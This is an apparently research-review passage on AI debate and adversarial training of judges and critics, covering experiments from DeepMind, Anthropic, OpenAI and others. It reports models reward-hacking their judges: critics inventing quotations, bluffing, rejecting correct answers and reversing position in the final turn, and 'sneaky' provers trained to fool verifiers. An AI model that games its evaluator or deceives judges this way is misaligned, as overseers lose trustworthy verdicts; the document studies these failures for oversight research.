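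A side experiment suggests why such tricks spread easily. Models trained on only a fifth of the problems learned both mathematics and reward hacking faster, but their mathematical skills carried over to new problems less well than their ability to persuade the judge. The researchers attribute this difference to the judge having much the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific.

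### Limiting the length of critiques

These results depended on limiting the critic's visible text. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the author's accuracy collapsed. The critic also has a built-in advantage because it can adapt its attack to the solution, while the author has to prepare for any attack.

Length probably helped because many AI judges favour longer texts. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that this bias varies between model families. In its tests, the Llama and Flash judges preferred longer responses even when the extra text was filler, whereas the Claude judge preferred shorter ones. A length limit that works with one judge may therefore be unnecessary or too loose with another.

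Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, stated in the prompt and backed by a penalty for exceeding them. The private reasoning had no limit. All three settings gave similar accuracy, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. They think hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless the developer restricts the players. But a word limit may also stop a critic from convincing the judge of an error, because some errors take more than 150 words to explain clearly.

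### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. This left the judge hardly able to solve the problems itself, so it had to rely more on the debaters.

The weakened judge's MCC fell fastest without a critic, more slowly with a critique, and most slowly when the author could also reply to the critique. The author's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge trained the author almost as well as the normal judge did with a critique alone. Its MCC started lower than the normal judge's but declined at about the same rate, so Kenton and colleagues suggested that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. In preliminary tests, adding a rebuttal did not help with the normal judge.

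The arguments were often poor. The critic invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the author had misread the problem, and the author answered with accusations and words in capital letters. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal. In one case, the critic vaguely told the judge to look closely at a correct calculation. The author explained why it was correct, and the judge accepted the solution.

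### When the instructions conflict with the reward

In some runs, Kenton and colleagues told the author to write a convincing solution with a wrong answer. In others, they also told the critic to defend wrong solutions and attack right ones. Accuracy started much lower than with ordinary instructions but recovered to roughly the same peak. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win votes than hiding an error.

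Debate was again more robust than the baseline. With the weakened judge, the baseline author spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore the instruction, then learned to exploit the judge. When both players had instructions to mislead the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training, which made the judge's verdicts worse. But the author's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

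Training overrode good instructions just as easily. The standard prompt told the critic to put the truth first and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did so, but by the end it rarely accepted a solution as correct and behaved the same way as a critic told only to make the strongest case against the solution. So a developer cannot keep a critic honest by instruction if training rewards something else.

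Kenton and colleagues call the instructions to mislead a relatively mild test. An author model that follows a bad instruction loses votes when it writes an obvious error, so training easily removes this behaviour. A model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might behave differently, and they leave that case to future work.

### Finding an error and getting it accepted

The critic's rewards stopped improving fairly early. To test whether it had reached its limit, the researchers kept the author fixed and trained only the critic, this time with true labels. In one version, the critic earned a reward for correctly stating whether a solution was right. In the other, it earned one when the frozen judge reached the right verdict after reading its argument.

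The critic became good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but it learned only slowly to bring the judge to the right verdict. Both versions used the same kind of solutions and labels. The main difference was that in one, the critic's reward depended on how the judge reacted.

A stubborn or noisy judge can prevent a critic from learning. Suppose a critic writes four critiques of a wrong solution, and all four identify the real error. If a stubborn judge keeps its initial verdict and gives every critique zero votes out of eight, the rewards are equal and the critic learns nothing about how to explain the error. If a noisy judge gives the critiques 2, 5, 3 and 4 votes by chance, training favours one of them for no good reason. Kenton and colleagues name stubbornness and noise as possible causes but did not investigate which was responsible.

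Finding an error is therefore a separate ability from getting the judge to accept it, which depends as much on the judge as on the critic. A more capable critic may not improve debate training if the judge cannot recognise a good argument. The critic's task was also harder in this experiment than in ordinary debate, where it only has to attack. Here it also had to defend correct solutions, and it could not gain by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

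### A critic that taught the judge to reject right answers

Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a similar one that another group ran at about the same time. In the other group's experiment, the author and critic were versions of Qwen3-30B, the judge was usually Llama 3.1 8B, and the problems came from the harder levels of MATH. The critic spoke once in the shorter form of the debate. In the longer form, the author replied and the critic spoke again.

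The author's answers improved. With the Llama judge, debate produced better answers than training without a critic, but worse answers than training with true labels. In the longer form, however, the judge became far less accurate after about the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotional language whether or not they contained an error. It had also learned to agree with the author at first and reverse its position in the final turn, when the author could no longer reply.

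Answers can improve even as the judge gets worse, because the author learns from differences in reward. Suppose that 80 of every 100 solutions are right, and that the judge at first accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 84% and its MCC is 0.50. Under the critic's influence, it later accepts only 30% of the right solutions and 5% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy drops to 43% and its MCC to 0.23, which counts as reward hacking by the critic. The judge is still more likely to accept a right solution than a wrong one, so the author still gains from being right. That incentive would disappear if the judge rejected everything.

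| | Google DeepMind experiment | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Author and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Hard for the starting model | Mostly within the starting model's reach |
| Length limit | 50–150 words per critique | 768 tokens per turn |
| Last speaker in the main debate | Critic | Critic |
| Judge's verdicts | Stable for much of training | Rejected more and more right answers |
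| Author's accuracy | Rose, then held | Rose |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise that the problems differed. Qwen could solve most of the problems it was given when it was allowed to reason at length, and they think this is why the other group limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Easy problems may also encourage unfounded critiques, because when few solutions are wrong, a critic must get correct ones rejected to win often.

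Critique length and the strength of the judge are better-supported explanations, because the DeepMind researchers varied both. Their critic also came to dominate when it could write at length, and it bluffed more with the weakened judge. In the other experiment, wrongful rejections increased more gradually when Qwen itself was the judge. Speaking last may have helped the critic, but it cannot explain the difference by itself, because the critic also spoke last in the main DeepMind version. The published Qwen results come from one random seed per setting, so chance may also have contributed. Carro and colleagues, who review both experiments, conclude that preventing the exploitation of judges remains an open challenge.

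### Selecting arguments in place of training

Training runs are expensive and change the author and critic together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment instead tried best-of-N selection, which changes no parameters. A model writes many responses, and the researchers keep the one the judge scores highest.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each exchange, and its score was the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. If the N solutions have ranks from 1 (lowest score) to N (highest), and the researchers draw n at random with replacement and keep the best, the solution with rank k has the probability

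$$P(k)=\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^{n}$$

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the judge's top-scoring solution is chosen 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice. Selection for the critic works the same way but favours critiques that lower the solution's score. The researchers could therefore strengthen the author and the critic independently.

On programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the author win more often but give fewer correct answers, which is reward hacking without any training. Adding an ordinary critique prevented this, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. A rebuttal also helped on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but it lowered accuracy on formal mathematical proofs. Giving the author more time to think worked better than debate on the proofs, but worse than debate on the other two tasks.

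Selecting stronger critiques made no detectable difference overall. But the evidence is limited, because the main experiment had only 28 questions across the three tasks, ten of them in programming. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet could solve sometimes, but no more than 60% of the time. They acknowledge that they could have missed a small benefit, though a repeat with 30 randomly chosen questions showed similar trends.

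Stronger critiques did help on five of the ten programming questions, where the critic could sometimes find an input that made the program fail. In one of these, the program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network. In one critique, the critic looked for a counterexample and found none, and the judge put the author's chance of being right at 59%. In another, the critic tested a network with two outer points joined to a central starting point and claimed that the formula gave 6 when the correct value was 4. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The formula does fail on this network, but the correct value is 5: one step out, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the other point. The judge therefore probably reached its correct verdict without checking the calculation.

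The finding that an ordinary critic is enough seems to conflict with experiments at Google DeepMind. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside the author gave results no better than the baseline, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that training both together was essential. A likely reason is that best-of-N selection starts afresh on each question, so the author cannot learn which errors a fixed critic overlooks and repeat them on later ones.

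## Training the judge or critic on adversarial material

In the language experiments with a frozen judge, only the author and critic learned. With on-policy judge training, the judge learns too, so each new trick earns reward for the model that found it but also becomes a training example for the judge.

### A judge trained alongside its debaters

Radhakrishnan tried this at Anthropic with fine-tuned versions of Claude 2 (*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*). The judge answered two-choice questions about a passage it couldn't see. Two copies of a debater, both of which could see the passage, argued for opposite answers. Each wrote one argument without reading the other's, and a program marked which of their quotations were genuine.

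A debater's main reward was ln(p/q), where p is the probability the judge gave to its answer and q the probability it gave to the other. If the judge was 80% sure of one answer, that side received 1.39 and the other −1.39. The judge learned by imitation from the same debates, training to reproduce the correct answer, which the researchers knew, after reading the debaters' latest arguments.

After 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge trained on the same questions without the arguments stayed at about 67%, so the improvement did not come from the questions alone. Every version of the main judge read arguments from the same range of debaters, so better arguments cannot explain the gain either. The trained judge also handled debaters of unequal strength better, though a large difference still reduced its accuracy. However,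 Radhakrishnan did not train a judge on a fixed collection of arguments or on consultancies, so the gain may have come from practice at reading arguments, whether or not the debaters kept adapting to the judge.

### An image game with perfect opponents

In August 2026, researchers published a simpler experiment that varied the judge's training and the presence of an opponent separately. It adapts a game from Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal. The judge, a small neural network, classifies an image into one of ten classes from only 4 of the image's 36 cells. An agent with access to the whole image names a class and chooses cells to reveal.

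In consultancy, the agent chooses all four cells and whichever class the judge will then rate most probable. In debate, an opponent chooses two of the four cells and tries to lower the judge's probability for the agent's class. A program chooses the agents' moves by searching the possible moves for the best one, rather than a trained model choosing them, so weak debaters cannot explain a poor result.

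The agent gets no reward for naming the true class and names whichever class it can best defend. The researchers mainly measure how often this class is the true one, because a developer would end up using the agent's answer. They used pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), and animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). Each dataset also had a "whitened" version without the simplest statistical differences between classes.

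The frozen judge had learned only from randomly chosen cells. With agents at full strength, the agent named the true class this often:

| Data set | Random cells | Consultancy | Debate, four turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
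| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

Debate beat consultancy on all six data sets, by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points depending on the data set and the number of turns. A consultant can choose from 58,905 sets of four cells, including rare ones that make the judge confident of a wrong class. For example, four cells of an 8 might look exactly like part of a 3. In a debate, an opponent chooses half of the cells and can usually prevent this.

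The opponent added little else. In the column for random cells, the agent chooses no evidence strategically and names the class that the judge favours on average over all possible sets. Full-strength debate scored between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above the results in that column. The researchers also weakened the agents by making them pick at random from their best few moves. With each protocol at its best strength, debate scored only 0.4 to 2.9 points higher than consultancy.

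They then trained new judges on the game itself. At each training step, the agents looked for their best moves against the current judge, and the judge learned to predict the true class from the cells they revealed. Some judges saw only the cells, and others also saw the class the agent claimed. The table gives the accuracy of the judges' own verdicts.

| Protocol | MNIST, claim hidden | MNIST, claim visible | Whitened FashionMNIST, claim visible |
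|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Debate, opponent only attacks, two turns | 92.3% | 93.3% | 75.3% |
| Debate, opponent only attacks, four turns | 85.2% | 88.9% | 65.5% |
| Debate, opponent names a class early, two turns | 58.4% | 94.0% | 76.1% |
| Debate, opponent names a class last, two turns | 87.8% | 94.1% | 75.4% |

No form of debate meaningfully beat consultancy once the judge had trained on the game. The largest lead on these data sets was under one point, and a lead of about one point in a separate run on CIFAR-10 was not statistically significant.

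The 58.4% comes from a flaw in one set of rules. An opponent that only attacks never has to defend an alternative, so some versions also required it to name a class. The agent's score was then the judge's probability for the agent's class minus its probability for the opponent's class. If both named the same class, the score was zero whatever they revealed, so neither had a reason to show useful cells. Making the opponent wait to name its class until all the cells were visible restored the incentive.

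Judges that could see the agent's claim learned mostly to accept it. Training on the true labels also taught them to discount a class that the cells contradicted, so the agent usually did best by being honest. These judges did about as well when the researchers hid which side had chosen each cell, so they hardly used the adversarial structure. The structure mattered more when the judge could not see the claim. Hiding which side had chosen each cell then lowered the judge's score by 5 points in the two-turn debate with a pure attacker and by 12 points in the four-turn version.

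The researchers conclude that the opponent mainly stops agents from exploiting an untrained judge. They found no sign that rebuttals let a judge settle harder questions, as complexity theory predicts. Training the judge also seems to prevent much of this exploitation. On whitened FashionMNIST, a consultant named the true class 50.6% of the time with the frozen judge and 75.5% with the trained one. But part of this difference may have arisen because the trained judge could see the claim and its consultant searched only 1,296 sets of cells per image.

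Such a game can also teach the judge a poor strategy. In a design the researchers abandoned, the judge learned only to decide whether the agent's claim was correct. Its training loss fell steadily, but in ten of thirteen versions the accuracy of the agents' answers dropped to chance, about 10%. This is probably because when agents are usually wrong, a judge can usually be right by rejecting every claim. The researchers therefore recommend training the judge to predict the answer instead of whether the claim is correct.

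The game is a poor test of debate's theoretical advantage. The judge is limited more by missing evidence than by computing power, and there is no long calculation for an opponent to narrow down to one line. The agents also cannot explain anything. When the researchers let them attach a one-bit message to each cell, the messages mostly repeated the claim and accuracy barely changed. Random cells are also fairly representative of an image, whereas random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about it. The experiment is a good reason to be cautious about successes with frozen judges, but it is much weaker evidence about how trained language models would judge written arguments.

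### Prover-verifier games

Most work on training evaluators against an opponent uses faulty solutions instead of debates. It goes back to prover-verifier games, which Anil and others proposed in 2021. A prover tries to convince a verifier, and the verifier learns to accept only correct claims. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, adapted the idea to language models at OpenAI, using school mathematics problems with known answers. Each round had three steps:

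1. A small verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. A larger model trained in two roles. As the "helpful" prover it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and as the "sneaky" prover for incorrect ones that did.
3. The new solutions joined the training data, and a fresh verifier learned from solutions from all the rounds so far.

To measure robustness, the researchers trained new sneaky provers against each verifier and counted the steps they needed to find an exploit. This number generally rose each round. After the initial round, a verifier trained with about a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted every attack of up to 8,000 steps. One trained with a thousandth remained exploitable until round four. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes more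 easily.

When the reward for the sneaky role put being wrong ahead of being convincing, the verifier's robustness did not improve steadily. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles had drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. Errors inserted by rule can leave similar stylistic traces.

Adversarial training may not require a designated opponent. In another variant, the researchers gave the prover no assigned role and trained it only to get high scores from the verifier, until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. They then added its solutions to the next verifier's training data. Later verifiers were generally harder to exploit in the same way, but not always harder to exploit with other kinds of attack. A developer could therefore use the results of ordinary reward hacking as adversarial examples.

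The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only to be correct, because it also had to satisfy a weak verifier. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes leaving the solver unchanged and training "translators" to rewrite its solutions as checkable proofs. The sneaky translator is given the right answer, so it can avoid that answer without solving the problem.

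### A critic trained on errors made to fool it

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, applied the same principle to single steps of a mathematical solution. Their critic and its opponent, a sneaky generator, both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and first learned their roles by imitation. The generator copied examples of correct steps turned into faulty ones. The critic copied about 21,800 critiques that another model had written and GPT-4 had shortened, keeping only those that agreed with human labels. One turn of the game then works as follows:

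1. A solver writes a correct solution, and the program picks one of its steps.
2. The sneaky generator chooses one of five types of error and rewrites the step to contain it.
3. The solver tries several times to finish the problem from the original step and from the altered one. The altered step counts as an error only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered step.
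4. The critic reads the problem, the solution so far and the altered step, and says whether the step is correct.
5. If the critic catches the error, it earns 1 and the generator earns −1. If it doesn't, the rewards are reversed.

The critic also receives unaltered steps, so it can't win by rejecting everything. The check in step 3 replaces human labels, but because it measures whether an error ruins the solution, it excludes errors that the solver would sometimes correct.

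The first row below shows the critic after imitation training alone, so it serves as the baseline for training on fixed examples. The last row shows a checker that another team fine-tuned on the human-labelled steps of PRM800K. Each ProcessBench score is the average of the share of correct steps and the share of faulty steps that the critic recognised.

| Critic | ProcessBench | PRM800K, correct steps accepted | PRM800K, errors caught | DeltaBench, correct steps accepted | DeltaBench, errors caught |
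|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 70.8% | 67.8% | 74.2% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
| After one round | 76.8% | 59.4% | 86.1% | 68.4% | 49.3% |
| After two rounds | 77.7% | 74.8% | 76.9% | 68.2% | 52.8% |
| Fixed-label checker | 69.7% | 74.4% | 72.8% | 90.1% | 26.8% |

The average improved on all three benchmarks, but not always because the critic caught more errors. On DeltaBench, which contains long solutions by reasoning models, the critic caught fewer errors after the game, but its average rose because it accepted many more correct steps. On PRM800K, most of the final improvement also came from accepting more correct steps. The game therefore made the critic better calibrated overall, but improved error detection less than one would infer from the averages.

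Another weakness of the comparison with imitation is that the later critics had received both fresh errors and reinforcement learning, while the first had received neither. A critic trained by reinforcement learning on the same number of ordinary errors would show how much the opponent contributed. In practical use, the twice-trained critic helped only slightly more than the fixed-label checker. A 32-billion-parameter solver scored 83.0% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, when the twice-trained critic checked each step, compared with 82.8% with the fixed-label checker and 78.0% alone.

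The two sides also had to be evenly matched. After one round, the new generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on their games lowered the critic's ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues then paired the new generator with the older critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. Training on those games instead raised the score to 77.7%.

### How the errors change

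*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a checker of reasoning steps against a generator that tries to fool it. The generator earns 1 for a faulty step that fools the checker, 0 for one that the checker catches, and −1 if the step turns out to be correct. The checker earns 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Half of the steps the checker trains on are correct, and the rest come from current and past generators so that it doesn't forget how to catch earlier kinds of error.

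One problem concerns a die with the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers on the die double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. The problem asks for the chance that the second roll is a 2. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it correctly worked out a chance of 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but averaged the two equally to get 1/4. An even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the right answer is 1/3 × 2/6 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 2/9.

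Juneja and colleagues used the checker to guide four solvers and compared it with the best checker trained on non-adaptive data. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points across five benchmarks and 5.3 points on JEEBench, which consists of engineering entrance questions. A plain average of the scores they list gives smaller gains of about 2.3 and 3.1 points. A 12-billion-parameter model trained with the checker as its source of reward reached 86.8% on MATH500, compared with 83.0% with the non-adaptive checker and 80.0% with a reward for correct final answers.

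The checker kept missing errors in which a solver applies a theorem without checking that its conditions hold. The researchers think the generator struggled to invent such errors. If so, the checker would rarely have seen them, which fits their finding that a larger generator improved results more than a larger checker did.

### A critic that names the likeliest fault

A long answer can go wrong in far more ways than a judge can check. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, have a critic pick out one suspected fault, which an external validator then checks. If the fault is real, the critic earns 1 and the generator that wrote the answer earns 0. If not, the rewards are reversed. The goal is

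$$\max_{\pi_g}\;\min_{\pi_c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,c)\right]$$

where the generator π_g writes an answer a to the task s, and the critic π_c chooses a requirement c. R is 1 if the answer meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is correct only if it meets every requirement, so one failure is enough to reject it. A perfect critic would find that failure and make the other checks unnecessary.

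In one test, the generator wrote short biographies. The critic's prompt, printed in the earlier version of the paper, *RLAC* (2025), tells the critic to find the sentence with the most clearly verifiable factual error and state the false claim in at most eight words. The validator compared that claim with Wikipedia. After training with 77,000 checks, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies in which 88.9% of the facts were correct. Checking every fact during training took 439,000 checks and gave 86.7%.

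Wu and colleagues also compared a critic that kept learning with one that stayed fixed. In programming, the fixed critic's test cases exposed a real error 42.3% of the time at first, but this fell to 33.9% because the generator learned to avoid its usual tests. The learning critic stayed above 39%. The final programs differed less. With the learning critic, 93.3% passed the HumanEval benchmark, compared with 92.1% with the fixed one, a difference of two problems out of 164.

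In the biography task, the generator also beat the fixed critic by writing less. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this led to slightly higher factual precision than training with the learning critic, 82.5% against 81.7%. But the shorter biographies contained fewer correct facts, an average of 17.8 compared with 21.6, which precision does not measure.

### Telling sound critiques from misleading ones

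A judge that reads critiques also has to distinguish valid ones from misleading ones. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the model that solves the problem to do this. In their Critic-Discernment Game, the solver first answers a mathematics question. If the answer is wrong, a helpful critic points out the mistake without correcting it, and if it is right, a misleading critic invents a mistake. The solver isn't told which critic it faces and has to decide whether to revise its answer.

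The solver is rewarded for ending with the right answer, with a larger reward if its first answer was also right. The helpful critic is rewarded when the solver corrects a wrong answer, and the misleading critic is rewarded when the solver abandons a right one. All three learn by imitating their own successful responses from this game.

After two rounds, the researchers tested whether the solver, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, could tell if a given step was correct. Its accuracy rose from 55.4% to 67.5% on MATH500 and from 64.4% to 69.3% on easier school problems. The model could usually solve the problems in the test, so the gain came from checking familiar work rather than learning new mathematics. GPT-4o located the faulty steps, and each test had only 400 items.

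Wang and colleagues also trained the solver without a game, by having it imitate its own solutions that had correct answers. This method scored 67.4 on an F1 measure of error detection for MATH500, compared with 71.4 for the full game and 64.4 before training. The game scored 68.9 with only the helpful critic and 69.7 with only the misleading one.

Removing a critic from training did more harm when the solver later had to review its own answers unaided. Reviewing raised accuracy on MATH500 by 1.4 points after training with both critics, but lowered it by 3.0 points after training with only the misleading critic and by 0.5 points after training with only the helpful one. The researchers suggest that a solver that always meets the same kind of critic learns to trust or ignore it without examining its objections. A judge trained only on debates in which the critic is usually right could likewise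 learn to trust the critic without checking.

### What an opponent can and cannot supply

A fixed set of examples becomes less useful as a judge improves, because the judge already gets most of them right. Reinforcement learning also needs some disagreement among judgements of the same error. If the judge catches an error 99% of the time, eight independent judgements will all agree 92% of the time. If it catches the error half the time, they will all agree less than 1% of the time. An opponent that learns to fool the current judge keeps producing errors that the judge catches only some of the time.

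*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) describes an adaptive curriculum in which one model corrupts its own reasoning and then learns to detect and repair the damage. In *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025), the opponent earns extra reward for errors that are harder to correct as well as to detect. The model that diagnoses those errors earns extra reward if its diagnosis leads to a successful correction.

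An opponent cannot decide what counts as an error. People who insert a bug on purpose usually know that the code is now wrong, but a model told to insert one may produce a harmless change or even an improvement. If the judge were punished for accepting it, training would make the judge worse. Every method in this section therefore takes its standard of correctness from elsewhere:

| Method | Adversarial material | Source of the standard |
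|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan's judge | Arguments for wrong answers | Known answers |
| Image game | Selectively revealed cells | True class labels |
| Prover-verifier game | Convincing wrong solutions | Answer key |
| SPC | Faulty steps | Solver's success rate, measured against known answers |
| Juneja and colleagues' checker | Faulty steps | Rule-based comparison with a reference solution |
| RLAC | Suspected faults | Wikipedia or test cases |
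| Critic-Discernment Game | False objections | Answer key |

Wu and colleagues tested this dependence by replacing the validator's decisions with random ones and keeping the rest of the adversarial game the same. After training, the biographies' accuracy had fallen slightly, from 61.9% to 60.7%.

Systematic errors in a validator could do more damage than random ones, because the generator could learn to exploit them. If the rules for comparing steps classified an unusual but valid step as an error, the generator would earn a reward whenever the checker accepted it. The generator would then write more such steps, and the checker would learn to reject valid work.

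### Imitation first, then debate

The methods can be combined so that imitation gives the judge its standard and debate gives the other models an incentive to expose errors. Irving and colleagues' original proposal and Arnesen and colleagues' experiment already had this structure. Radhakrishnan's update adds joint training of judge and debaters, followed by a test on a new task. Together they give this recipe:

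1. Collect debates on many tasks and have people judge them. Where the true answer is known, use it to correct their verdicts.
2. Train the judge to reproduce these verdicts from the transcripts.
3. Train debaters against the judge, and keep adding their latest debates, with new verdicts, to the judge's training data.
4. Freeze the judge and train a new debater on a different task, without using the answers.
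5. Use the known answers for that task only to measure whether the judge's verdicts are still reliable.

Radhakrishnan proposed the last two steps as future work. They matter most, because a judge that is useful only on its training tasks offers little beyond an answer key. The update recommends testing the judge with a new debater that shares no parameters with the debater that helped train it.

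Human verdicts can serve as labels in the first step when questions have no answer key, but a judge that imitates them will also learn people's systematic mistakes, which debaters can then exploit. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a judge's systematic errors let a dishonest debater win, and in which a more varied panel of judges may reduce the risk. Under the Anthropic agenda behind Radhakrishnan's work, a debate can also end undecided, so an argument doesn't have to win just because it is too tangled to refute.

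Once the judge is frozen in step 4, the debaters may again learn to exploit it. A developer can postpone this by periodically collecting human verdicts on recent debates and retraining the judge on them. This takes much less human work than having people judge every debate, but the interval between retrainings has to be shorter than the time the debaters need to find a new weakness.

The image experiment suggests another control: the developer can train a second judge on consultancies, using the same number of verdicts, and then train a consultant against it. If the second judge performs as well as the first on the new task, the benefit came from training on persuasive material and the opponent was unnecessary.

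## Tasks with no answer key

Most experiments on debate and imitation use mathematics, programming or reading questions, because researchers need known answers to tell whether a judge is right. Developers also want AI judges for research proposals, policy arguments and creative writing, which have no known answers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants benchmarks for such tasks and cites research advice as an example.

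Suppose an essay argues that a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. A judge can check the essay's traffic figures, but nobody can yet check its forecast that traffic will fall by a fifth, and no fact settles whether shorter journeys matter more than the cost to poorer drivers. Two experts who accept every figure can therefore still reach opposite verdicts. If one of them writes an example judgement, it will contain that expert's preferences and forecasting errors, and a judge trained to imitate it will learn those too. In the debates about short stories, a genuine quotation could settle the dispute, but a debate about this essay may end at a claim that the judge cannot check.

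### How far experts agree

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how often experienced researchers agree about proposals for AI safety research, and how well models predict their preferences. They started with 93 proposals presented in Anthropic's Fellows Program, a research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals. The researchers discarded the poor questions, added some of their own, and had the model write three new proposals for each of 45 questions.

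Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. Four of them individually scored each group of three proposals, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues could then compare a researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with the other pair 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Afterwards they agreed 49% of the time, so discussion alone did not bring people closer to experts outside the conversation. Agreement rose only for judgements made with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and each of those two figures is based on fewer than 80 comparisons.

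For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals where one researcher's overall scores differed by at least two points and that researcher was strongly confident after discussion. They let each proposal appear in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, each labelled with that researcher's preference. To estimate how well another expert would do, they drew a score for each proposal from one member of the other pair of researchers, and the higher score matched the label 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where a single researcher from outside the discussion had scored both proposals.

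A rough calculation shows what such figures mean for imitation. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two experts each pick it with probability a, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree})=a^{2}+(1-a)^{2}$$

At 53% agreement, a is about 0.62, so 38% of the unfiltered preferences would be wrong. At 77% agreement, a is about 0.87 and 13% would be wrong, so even a perfect judge would match only about 87% of the benchmark's labels. The real error rate could be higher, because experts with similar training may make the same mistakes and so agree more often without being right.

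The filtering is labor-intensive. The schedule that Baig and colleagues describe implies that the scoring and discussion took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or nearly an hour for each pair that survived. The filtering also removed the close decisions, which a deployed judge will often have to make.

### How models did on the same pairs

Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, choosing the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Every other model scored within the range expected from guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on other benchmarks. A model that guesses on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so small differences between models mean little.

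Some failures had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions in the rubric not to. This seemed to drive 42% of their verdicts when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when they answered different questions. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 points.

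Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the other 74 pairs. Given its overall score, this implies it matched only about four of the 18 labels on same-question pairs, where guessing would match nine. It seems to have consistently applied the wrong criterion to those pairs. However, more reasoning raised its overall score, from 48% at the lowest effort to 60% at the highest.

Baig and colleagues found that skill in programming and mathematics does not automatically bring agreement with experts about research. They did not train any model on the researchers' judgements, so their results do not show whether imitation could produce that agreement. The closest they came to testing this was putting some of the researchers' preferences in the prompt, which improved GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy but not Opus 5's. The models' written explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular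 researcher tended to like. A judge fine-tuned on the same examples could learn the same shortcuts.

*TASTE* did not test debate either. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader objected that the human experts had talked to each other and the models had not. One of the benchmark's developers conceded that it would be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers after discussion, but thought that extra reasoning effort would strengthen a model more than a staged conversation would. Another reader calculated that the experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so the judgements on both sides may not have been well considered.

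The labels are also predictions about research that nobody had carried out, so a model whose answers differ from them could be right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring results. A model receives one of eight open-ended AI research problems, designs experiments and interprets the outcomes. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments. *TasteVal* measures how much computing the model needs to match the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

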